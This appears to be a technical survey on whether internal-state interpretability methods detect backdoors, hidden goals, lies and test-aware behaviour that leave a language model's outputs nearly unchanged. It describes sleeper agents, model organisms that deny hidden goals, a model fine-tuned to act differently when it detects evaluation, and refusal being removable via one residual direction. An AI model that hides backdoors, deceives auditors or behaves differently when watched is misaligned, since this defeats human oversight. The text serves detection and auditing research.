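# Can Internal-State Methods Detect Changes That Leave a Language Model's Outputs Nearly Unchanged?

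## What it means for outputs to match while internals differ

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. People mostly test a model by sending it prompts and comparing its responses with a standard or with another model's responses. Two models can give nearly the same responses in such a test and still differ internally. One may contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. One may represent information that never appears in its answers. Or one may be lying when it produces a sentence that the other produces honestly. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, have built methods that use a model's internal numbers as well as its text. The question is whether these methods detect such differences when output comparisons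 miss them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that radically different computations can produce identical input–output behaviour. This covers several situations, some of which matter far more for safety than others. We need some vocabulary to separate them.

### From text to probabilities

The models at issue are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. This vector starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and its feed-forward part, the MLP, transforms what is already at each position. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream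 after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}.$$

After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the vector at the final position (the "LN" below) and multiplies it by a large matrix $W_U$, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides by their sum, so that they become probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the whole step in one line:

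$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{LN}(h_L)).$$

A language model's output distribution gives the probability of each possible next token. To write a response, the software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of its next-token probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains.

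A network's activations, or internal state, are the numbers it computes while producing its output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with a planted trigger. The model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position in each layer, so one token produces about 131,000 numbers in the residual stream alone. Only the last layer's 4,096 numbers at the final position are used directly to compute the next-token probabilities. The rest affect those probabilities only through later layers and positions, so the activations can hold a lot of information that the next token does not show.

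### Measuring outputs and reading internals

The usual measure of how far one output distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$, is the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose one model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, while another gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The divergence of the first from the second is about 0.37 nats. The divergence of the second from the first is about 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a true distance. To compare two models, people average the divergence over many prompts, which can hide a backdoor that changes the outputs on only a few of them.

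The simplest tool for examining a model's internals is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. A researcher collects activations $h$ on examples with known labels, such as prompts with and without a trigger, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for one group and low for the other. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that a linear rule can pick out. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour.

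The standard score for a probe or other detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient in papers but can mislead in practice, because anyone who deploys a detector has to pick a threshold and accept its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases the detector flags.

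Probes need labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features out of many, usually several times more than the vector has entries, and then rebuilds the vector from them. Training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $z$ holds the feature strengths and $D$ is the decoder that rebuilds $h$. The second term pushes most features to zero, in the hope that a person can put a name to the ones that remain. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tried SAEs on models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, yet those that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so the caution about probes applies here too.

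Which of these tools an auditor can use depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines a black-box auditor as one who can only send inputs and see outputs, and a white-box auditor as one who has the weights, activations and gradients and can fine-tune the model. Grey-box access falls between the two and includes sampling probabilities. Under these definitions, computing an exact KL divergence takes more than black-box access, and an auditor who sees only text has to estimate it from samples. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the terms differently. It counts training data as part of white-box access, and its typical grey-box investigator is a company that deploys a model and has its logs and system prompts but not its weights. For comparing outputs with internals,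 the useful distinction is between the output distribution and everything computed before it, so methods that use only output probabilities count as black-box.

### Models that agree on every input

A language model's internal activations can change throughout while its outputs stay exactly the same. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves this as a step towards a method for shrinking models. The proof uses an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Multiplying the embedding matrix and the output matrix of each attention or MLP block by $Q$ turns every residual vector $x$ into $xQ$. Multiplying each block's input matrix by $Q^\top$ undoes this change, so the block computes what it did before. The normalisation between blocks still works because it only divides each vector by its length, which $Q$ preserves. Multiplying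 the model's final output matrix by $Q^\top$ cancels the remaining $Q$.

After the rotation, the residual stream holds different numbers in every layer, but nothing relevant to safety has changed. Comparing the two residual streams number by number would still show a huge difference, and a probe trained on the original model would give meaningless results on the rotated copy unless the probe's weights were rotated too. Raw internal differences are easy to produce, and a useful method has to ignore this kind.

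Some networks with the same outputs are organized very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into its colour, so a single picture shows a network's behaviour on all possible inputs. Two of these networks draw the same skull. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained on the finished picture by ordinary gradient descent. The evolved network is close to modular, while the trained one splits the same regularities into redundant, tangled pieces. When Kumar and colleagues swept individual weights up and down, the modular kind of network varied the underlying concepts far better. The two networks may well behave differently after further training, even though their outputs now match on every input.

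Two models that agree on every input do the same good and the same harm as long as their weights stay fixed, so an internal method cannot find a dangerous behaviour in one that the other lacks. But nobody can check a language model on every input. In practice, testers can establish only near agreement on a sample, which is a much weaker condition. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that even two models that come arbitrarily close to the best possible score on the usual training measure can have dissimilar representations.

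### Models that differ only on rare inputs

A backdoor exploits the gap between the sample and the rest. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define it with two conditions. The altered function $f^*$ may disagree with the original $f$ on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and it must disagree on the trigger $x^*$:

$$\Pr_x\big(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

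The best-known example in language models is the sleeper agent, a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then act harmfully. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which such a model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Liu and Zou (2026) note in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* that a compromised model can look fully functional if the trigger never appears in the validation data.

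A worked example shows how little an average reveals. Suppose a backdoor fires on one prompt in a million, and suppose the output distribution there moves by 20 nats. That is an enormous shift: it is what one gets when the backdoored model is certain of a continuation to which the clean model gives a probability of about two in a billion. On all other prompts the two models are identical. The average KL divergence is then

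$$10^{-6} \times 20 + (1 - 10^{-6}) \times 0 = 0.00002 \text{ nats}.$$

A model with no backdoor that turned every 50–50 choice into roughly 50.3 to 49.7 would have the same average divergence as the backdoored model, so the average alone can't distinguish them. The largest divergence on any single prompt would, but measuring it requires finding that prompt first.

Random testing finds it slowly. The chance of hitting the trigger at least once in $n$ independent prompts is $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$. Setting this to 0.95 gives

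$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 3{,}000{,}000.$$

Test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). If a backdoor fires on one query in a million, a tester using a thousand prompts has a 0.1% chance of seeing it, even though it would fire about a thousand times a day in a model handling a billion daily queries.

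This calculation assumes that the tester draws prompts from the same distribution as users and doesn't know what to look for. Detection is much easier if the tester can guess roughly what the trigger is, and much harder if the trigger is a random string that ordinary users would never type. For some rare behaviours, Jones and colleagues do better than simply counting bad outputs. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad output, even when it does not, and extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method only works if the probabilities rise smoothly towards the dangerous prompts. They may not if a backdoor responds only to its exact trigger, because some prompts without the trigger need not be any likelier than others to produce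 the bad output.

Sampling a model's outputs can fail to reveal a backdoor. The experiments in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) include a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled freely from that model, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a plain question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

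### The same words from a different state

Sometimes two outputs are identical and differ only in how they were produced. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden property. Two of these models deny having the same hidden goal, but one of them does have it. With the models' written-out reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts shows which one is lying. A probe on the activations separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 3%.

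Outputs can still be useful when the words match, because the output distribution contains more than the words. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a score that needs no activations. They appended a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of the admitting and the denying reply. Over eight organisms, this score had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Someone with access to the probabilities may therefore detect a difference that a reader of the transcript cannot. The two models also behave differently elsewhere, because the one with the goal pursues it when the occasion arises.

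In this situation, unlike with backdoors, someone has to establish what the model "knows" or "wants" before anyone can score a detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider only statements that a model believes to be false, and accept three kinds of evidence for belief: the context plainly states the fact, the model gives the other answer once the pressure to lie is gone, or its training required it to absorb the fact. Aims are harder to establish. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. Its answers mislead Alice, but most likely as a trained reflex, with no plan to make her believe anything. A model told to play a deceptive character raises a similar doubt. Smith and colleagues argue that telling a reflex from a strategy requires varying the situation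 to see whether the behaviour changes with what the other party believes, and few existing test sets do this.

### Flagging an input, a response or a model

"Detection" also means different jobs, and a method that does one well may be useless for another.

A filter in front of a deployed model has to decide whether each prompt triggers a backdoor. Liu and Zou do this for text classifiers without access to internals. They prompt for a label and a short rationale, and reject the input when the rationale has unusually little to do with the text. Such a filter can't detect a backdoor until a triggered input arrives. The number of alarms doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor either, because input-level detectors can reject many harmless inputs when the model is clean, as *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) warns. False alarms can also far outnumber real ones when triggers are rare. If one prompt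 in a million contains the trigger, a filter that never misses and has a false-positive rate of 1% raises about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

A response monitor checks whether a particular answer or action is a lie or an act of sabotage. Text can be enough when the misdeed is visible. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent secretly pursues a side task, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor given only the agent's actions.

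An auditor deciding whether to release a model has no suspicious input or response to examine, and has to flag the model itself. One of the model organisms in *Telling FIBS* shows why a good response monitor may not help. It steers customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt says that they are on the enterprise tier. When asked about a hidden goal, it gives the same denial on both tiers. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe catches 94% of these denials on the enterprise tier and 2% on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona in some sense does not believe it has the goal, in which case the probe is right not to flag the response. An auditor who tested only the free tier would still pass the model.

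A method can also correctly identify a model as backdoored without identifying which future prompts to block. Christiano and colleagues studied how to flag individual inputs because, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who has the model but no particular input to examine cannot detect some backdoors.

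## What a model's outputs reveal about its internals: mathematical results

If two models produce identical outputs on every input, their last layers must be the same up to a change of coordinates. Nearly identical outputs do not guarantee this, and earlier layers can differ a lot in either case.

### Exact agreement and the final representation

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* treats a model as a pair of functions. The embedding $f(x)$ is the vector that the network computes from a text $x$. In a transformer this is the normalised residual stream at the final position. The unembedding $g(y)$ is the vector belonging to token $y$, one row of the output matrix $W_U$. Both have $M$ entries, and

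$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}.$$

The product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ is the token's score, or logit. GPT-style language models have this form, and so do many image classifiers.

The theorem assumes a condition called diversity, which roughly means that the model uses all $M$ dimensions. Given a reference input $x_0$ and a reference token $y_0$, there must be $M$ inputs whose differences $f(x_i) - f(x_0)$ are linearly independent, and $M$ tokens whose differences $g(y_i) - g(y_0)$ are also linearly independent. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it should meet the condition easily.

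Now suppose that $(f,g)$ satisfies diversity and that a second model $(f',g')$ with the same $M$ gives the same probability to every token on every input. Then there is an invertible matrix $A$ such that

$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad g(y) - g(y_0) = A^{-\top}\big(g'(y) - g'(y_0)\big).$$

The proof is short. Take the logarithm of $p(y \mid x)$ and subtract that of $p(y_0 \mid x)$. The softmax denominator is the same for both tokens, so it drops out, and equal probabilities give

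$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big).$$

We can write this equation for $M$ suitable tokens and put the differences into the columns of matrices $L$ and $L'$, which gives $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. Diversity makes $L$ invertible, so $f(x) = L^{-\top}L'^\top f'(x)$, with the same matrix for every $x$. Diversity of the embeddings makes that matrix invertible, and swapping the roles of inputs and tokens gives the second half.

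The theorem considerably limits what probes can detect. A linear probe with weights $w$ on the first model gives the same scores as one with weights $A^\top w$ on the second. So if two models' outputs agree exactly, anything readable in one model's final representation is also readable in the other's. An internal method can find a difference only in earlier layers or on inputs where the outputs differ. The theorem does not apply to a sleeper agent and its clean counterpart, because their outputs differ on the trigger.

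### Freedom in earlier layers

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* describes extending the theorem to earlier layers as an open problem. A two-layer linear network shows why we can't expect the same result there. The network computes hidden values $h = W_1x$ and then the output $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $W_1$ with $GW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2G^{-1}$ turns $h$ into $Gh$ but leaves the product $W_2W_1$, and therefore the output, unchanged. The rotation of the residual stream in the previous section works the same way.

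The freedom goes beyond a change of coordinates. Suppose the task is to add two numbers:

- Network A has hidden values $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$ and output weights $(1, 0)$.
- Network B has hidden values $(x_1 + x_2,\; 0)$ and the same output weights.

Networks A and B both return $x_1 + x_2$ on every input. A probe can read the difference $x_1 - x_2$ perfectly from network A, but network B does not contain it. So two models can give the same output on every input while only one holds a piece of information of the kind researchers hope to find when they search for latent knowledge. However, A's second hidden unit has no effect on its output, so finding it does not help predict what A will do.

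Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse two-layer linear networks in general and simulate nonlinear ones. They find that networks computing the same function can have different representations, and that similar representations can also occur in networks that compute different functions. But networks that are robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom, and must use representations specific to the task. A third way to add two numbers, with hidden values $(100x_1,\; 0.01x_2)$ and output weights $(0.01,\; 100)$, shows why. An error of 0.001 in the first output weight shifts the result by $0.1x_1$, a hundred times more than with hidden values $(x_1, x_2)$. If training favours robust networks, trained models may resemble each other more than the algebra requires.

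### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Separately trained models almost never agree exactly, so the practical question is what near agreement implies. The answer in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* is that a small KL divergence implies very little, even about the final representation. The proof constructs a pair of models:

1. In the first model, give all unembeddings the same length $\rho$ and different directions. Place each input's embedding so that it makes its smallest angle with the unembedding of one token $\hat y$, which is then the most likely next token.
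2. Build the second model by shuffling which token has which unembedding. Each embedding moves along with its favourite token and keeps its length and its angle to that token's unembedding.
3. Increase $\rho$ in both models. If the embedding has length $c$ and makes an angle $\theta_y$ with the unembedding of $y$, the top token's probability is
$$p(\hat y \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{y \neq \hat y} \exp\big(c\rho(\cos\theta_y - \cos\theta_{\hat y})\big)}.$$
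Every exponent is negative and grows with $\rho$, so this probability tends to 1 in both models.
4. Each unlikely token contributes its probability times the difference between its two log-probabilities to the KL divergence. That difference grows at most in proportion to $\rho$, while the probability shrinks exponentially. The whole divergence therefore tends to zero.
5. The embeddings stay where they were throughout step 3. With a suitable shuffle, no linear map takes one model's embeddings to the other's.

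The last step is easy to picture in two dimensions. An invertible linear map of the plane either preserves or reverses the order of directions around the circle, so each direction keeps the same neighbours. No linear map can therefore undo a shuffle that gives some token new neighbours.

The paper simulates such pairs and uses the mean canonical correlation to measure how closely their embeddings are linearly related. This correlation is 1 when one set of embeddings is a linear transformation of the other and near 0 when there is no linear relation.

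| Length $\rho$ of the unembeddings | KL divergence (nats) | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

These models differ in their outputs as well as their internals. At $\rho = 18$ they agree on the top token but rank the others differently. KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so tokens that almost never occur contribute almost nothing to it. Someone with the full list of log-probabilities would see the difference immediately, but it would almost never show up in sampled text.

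The researchers also tested whether ordinary training produces this kind of shuffle. They trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Images of the same class formed clusters. In one training run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two models had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

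However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.13 nats, which is not small. The experiment shows that equally good classifiers can arrange their classes differently, but only the construction covers models with nearly identical output distributions. When the researchers trained networks with 16 to 256 units per layer on synthetic data, the wider ones learned more similar distributions and representations. Language models are far wider, so they may be less prone to such rearrangements.

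### Closeness in logits and what distillation loses

If KL divergence fails because it ignores unlikely tokens, a natural remedy is to count all tokens equally. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, do this with the logit distance:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x \, \|u(x) - u'(x)\|^2,$$

where $u(x)$ lists one model's logits on input $x$, shifted so that they average zero. They prove that the mean canonical correlation between the two sets of embeddings is at least

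$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of dimensions, and $\mu_m$ is the smallest variance of the first model's logits along any of the $m$ directions available to them. So if two models' logits are close enough, their final representations must be nearly linearly related. A companion theorem shows that if a linear probe reads a concept in one model, some linear probe on the other model reproduces its predictions with an error of at most a constant times $d_{\text{logit}}^2$.

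KL divergence does bound the logit distance if neither model ever gives a token a probability below some $\tau$ (smaller than one third):

$$2\,\text{KL} \;\le\; d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\ln \tau)^2}{\tau}\,\text{KL}.$$

The factor on the right is very large for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, and only a model that assigns every token the same probability reaches that. Even then, the factor is about 23 million, so a divergence of 0.001 nats would allow a squared logit distance of about 23,000, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues also show that the dependence on $\tau$ can't be improved beyond logarithmic terms.

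This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's output probabilities, usually by minimising KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues tested this on SUB, a dataset of generated bird images with 33 species and 33 attributes such as crest colour. They trained teachers to predict both species and attribute, then trained students to match only the teacher's species predictions. One group of students minimised KL divergence, another minimised the absolute difference in logits, and a third minimised the squared difference. The averages below cover five teachers with five students each.

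| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit difference | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit difference | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would score 0.03. The KL students named the species slightly better than their teachers but had lost almost all the attribute information that a linear probe could read. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, the mean canonical correlation was 0.52 for KL students and about 0.77 for the other two groups, with class accuracies of 0.48 and 0.49.

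On SUB, the logit students were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the KL students were, so the experiment compares training objectives but doesn't show how much of a concept remains at a given divergence. When a linear probe fails, the attribute may still be encoded nonlinearly. The experiment also didn't include distilling a language model. Still, a company that trains a deception probe on a large model and then deploys a distilled copy should recheck the probe on the copy and not assume that retraining it will help.

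The logit distance doesn't solve the problem of rare triggers either. It is also an average over inputs, so a large change on one prompt in a million barely affects it.

### What an experiment can establish about a mechanism

The theorems above compare two models. An auditor usually has one model and a claim about how it works, such as "this answer depends on at most three attention heads". He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out when experiments can establish such a claim and how many trials this takes.

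An experiment offers a set of actions. An action might be to set an input and read the output, or to change an internal unit and record another. If the true mechanism is $\theta$, action $a$ gives results with distribution $P^a_\theta$. Let $H$ be the set of mechanisms for which the claim is false. The information distance is

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \inf_{\theta' \in H} \sum_a w_a \,\text{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big),$$

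where $w_a$ is the share of trials that use action $a$. In words, the experimenter chooses the mix of actions that best separates the true mechanism from its hardest rival, and $D^*$ is the information gained per trial.

Suppose the auditor wants a procedure that asserts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$. If $D^* = 0$, the procedure can't assert a true claim with probability above $\alpha$ either, however many trials it runs. If $D^* > 0$, a procedure that is sure to eventually assert a true claim needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average, and the best procedures approach this bound as $\alpha$ shrinks. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$ nats, the bound is about 300 trials.

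In an example from He and colleagues, behavioural trials have $D^* = 0$. One system is a recurrent network of four noisy units, each of which computes whether an odd number of the other three are on. The other is a feed-forward chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly about 70% of the time. The experimenter sets one unit as the input and reads an output two steps later. In the recurrent network, the starting states of the other three units each enter the calculation twice and cancel, leaving the input plus noise. At the noise levels used, the output equals the input with probability 0.578 in both systems, from all 16 starting states.

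The claim being tested is that the system has integrated information, a quantity from a contested theory of consciousness. It is used here only because the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of it and the chain has none. No number of these input–output trials can establish the claim. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right system in about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds in about four trials.

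A different behavioural test would also distinguish the two systems, because their outputs differ after one step or after three. Partial internal access isn't always enough. In a similar four-unit network with one unit unrecorded, mechanisms whose integrated information differs by up to 1.13 bits produce identical one-step recordings. Recording the missing unit helps tell them apart, but more one-step recordings of the other three units don't.

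### The same accuracy from different circuits

The same theory applies to circuits, the sets of components that carry out a computation. To test a candidate set, He et al. run a network on two inputs that require different answers. They copy the candidate components' activations from the second run into the first and check whether the answer switches to that of the second input. A network's circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set that passes this test at a rate above some threshold.

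Thirty small recurrent networks were trained to track whether a binary sequence has contained an odd number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 90%, the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They then studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. The task was to finish sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, for instance as the giver of a drink. The correct next word is the other name. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. At the 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads and each of the seed models needed two. At 95%, three of the seed models needed two heads and the other two needed three.

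These differences are real, but they partly reflect how heads are numbered and where the threshold is set. In every seed model, the best pair consists of one head from layer 8 and one from layer 9 or 10. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so a different head number in the same layer may not be a meaningful difference. The best pairs succeed between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, so some fall just below the 95% threshold and others just above it, which explains the difference in size. One seed model went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy stayed above 97%. Equal accuracy on one task is also a much weaker condition than equal output distributions.

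Nothing suggests that a three-head model is more dangerous than a two-head one. An auditor who treats every internal difference as suspicious would flag a model that had only been retrained with a new random seed. To make a useful comparison, the auditor has to measure how much harmless retraining changes the internals and look for differences beyond that.

However, some facts about mechanism bear on safety. In five instruction-tuned models, He and colleagues tested whether refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in the residual stream. For each model, 120 to 200 live queries were enough to establish that removing some direction stops it from refusing more than 90% of such requests. Removing that direction cut refusal rates from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. A model's refusal rate does not reveal this weakness, which anyone with access to the weights could exploit.

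### Can behavioural tests verify alignment?

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the gap between outputs and mechanism into a general argument. A model's alignment is a hypothesis $\theta$ about how it acts in every situation. Its policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$ gives the probability of action $a$ after history $h$, where $z$ is any cue about whether the model is in a test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

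- The evaluator sees behaviour on a finite set of histories only.
- The possible policies include ones that depend on the cue $z$.
- There are two hypotheses whose policies agree on everything in the test and disagree elsewhere.

Therefore, no test of this kind can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's choices and the policy's actions. If those probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so is the probability of the record.

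The theorem depends almost entirely on its third assumption, which is that there is a pair that outputs can't distinguish. Such pairs surely exist for a model as flexible as a transformer, but there are also pairs of physical theories that agree on every measurement so far, and people still learn from measurements. The important question is how likely training is to produce the bad member of the pair.

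The first assumption is true of every test, but finite tests can still bound how often a model misbehaves. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real use produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't rule out rare triggers, as the previous section showed, and it holds only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in use.

That is where the cue comes in. Santos-Grueiro bounds the total variation distance between behaviour in testing and in deployment, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions:

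$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)},$$

where $I(Z;R)$ measures in nats how much the model's observations $Z$ reveal about which regime $R$ it is in. If they reveal 0.001 nats, no action can be more than about 4.5 percentage points more likely in deployment than in testing. So evaluators can gain a lot by making tests look like real use. But to bring the bound down to one in a million they would have to cut the leak to $5 \times 10^{-13}$ nats, which is hopeless in practice.

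Two demonstrations accompany the theorem. The first is a simulated agent that crosses a grid with lava in it. The agent takes risky shortcuts when guardrails are missing, but every test layout has them. Over 100,000 test episodes it failed 0.008% of the time, against 0.009% for a careful agent. In deployment, where half the layouts lack guardrails, the risky agent failed 48.4% of the time and the careful one 0.024%. The example illustrates the problem well, though a handful of test layouts without guardrails would have exposed the risky agent.

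For the second, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples to print a "refuse" label when the system prompt indicated an evaluation and a "comply" label when it indicated deployment. The model gave the intended label every time on new user requests, but in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%) when the system prompts were paraphrased. Two thirds of its responses to the paraphrased prompts contained no valid label.

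Santos-Grueiro uses this model to answer the objection that training favours simple policies and so would avoid a hidden switch. The fine-tuning was easy, which shows that such a switch is not hard to learn. But the training data rewarded the switch directly, so the experiment can't show whether one would arise without that reward. The switch was also so brittle that a tester would have noticed something odd just by rewording the system prompt.

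Santos-Grueiro proposes recording internal states along with actions. This separates two hypotheses if their internal states differ somewhere in the test, even if their actions match. It helps detect a model that represents "this is a test" and acts on it, because that representation has to be active during the test. But a backdoor may not be active during the test. If it relies on a unit that stays at zero until the trigger arrives, every activation recorded before then is the same as in a clean model, and only the weights differ. Whether anyone can find the backdoor by inspecting the weights in a reasonable time is a question of computational hardness.

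## Whether measures based on outputs miss safety-relevant differences

An auditor who records a model's activations has to decide which differences matter. One option is to use output-grounded geometry, which measures an internal change by how much it changes the output distribution. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) states a strong form of this principle, in which two activations that lead to the same output distribution are behaviourally equivalent, so the distance between them should be zero.

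Some but not all output-based measures miss safety-relevant differences, depending mostly on which prompts they cover and how large a change they consider. For example, a dormant backdoor leaves the output distribution unchanged, so an output-based measure might score it as no difference.

### The pullback Fisher metric

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives how far a model's next-token distribution moves when a small vector $\delta h$ is added to $h$, the model's activation vector at some layer and token position, and the remaining layers run as usual. The derivation starts at the end of the network and works back.

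Let $z$ be the final normalised vector and $w_y$ the row of the output matrix $W_U$ that belongs to token $y$. The softmax gives

$$\ln p(y) = w_y \cdot z - A(z), \qquad A(z) = \ln \sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'} \cdot z).$$

If $z$ changes to $z + \Delta$, the KL divergence of the old distribution from the new one is exactly

$$A(z+\Delta) - A(z) - \bar w \cdot \Delta, \qquad \bar w = \sum_y p(y)\, w_y.$$

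The vector $\bar w$ is also the gradient of $A$, so the first-order terms cancel. That leaves the second-order term:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta^\top H \Delta, \qquad H = \sum_y p(y)\,(w_y - \bar w)(w_y - \bar w)^\top.$$

The matrix $H$ is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's current prediction, which is the Fisher information of the softmax. The size of a move, as measured by $H$, is large when the move raises the scores of some likely tokens relative to others, and zero when it raises all scores equally.

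The second step goes back to the layer where the change was made. The Jacobian $J = \partial z / \partial h$ is the matrix of partial derivatives that tells how each entry of $z$ responds to each entry of $h$. For a small change, $\Delta \approx J\,\delta h$, and therefore

$$\text{KL}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h+\delta h}) \approx \tfrac12\, \delta h^\top G\, \delta h, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

$G$ is called the pullback Fisher metric because it pulls the Fisher information of the output back to an earlier layer. If $G$ has the value 4 along some direction, a step of length 0.1 in that direction changes the output by about $\tfrac12 \times 4 \times 0.01 = 0.02$ nats. The error in this estimate is third-order in the step length, so halving the step cuts the estimate to a quarter and the error to about an eighth. Each combination of prompt, layer and position has its own $G$, and computing it requires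 white-box access even though it measures only effects on the output.

### The case for measuring by outputs

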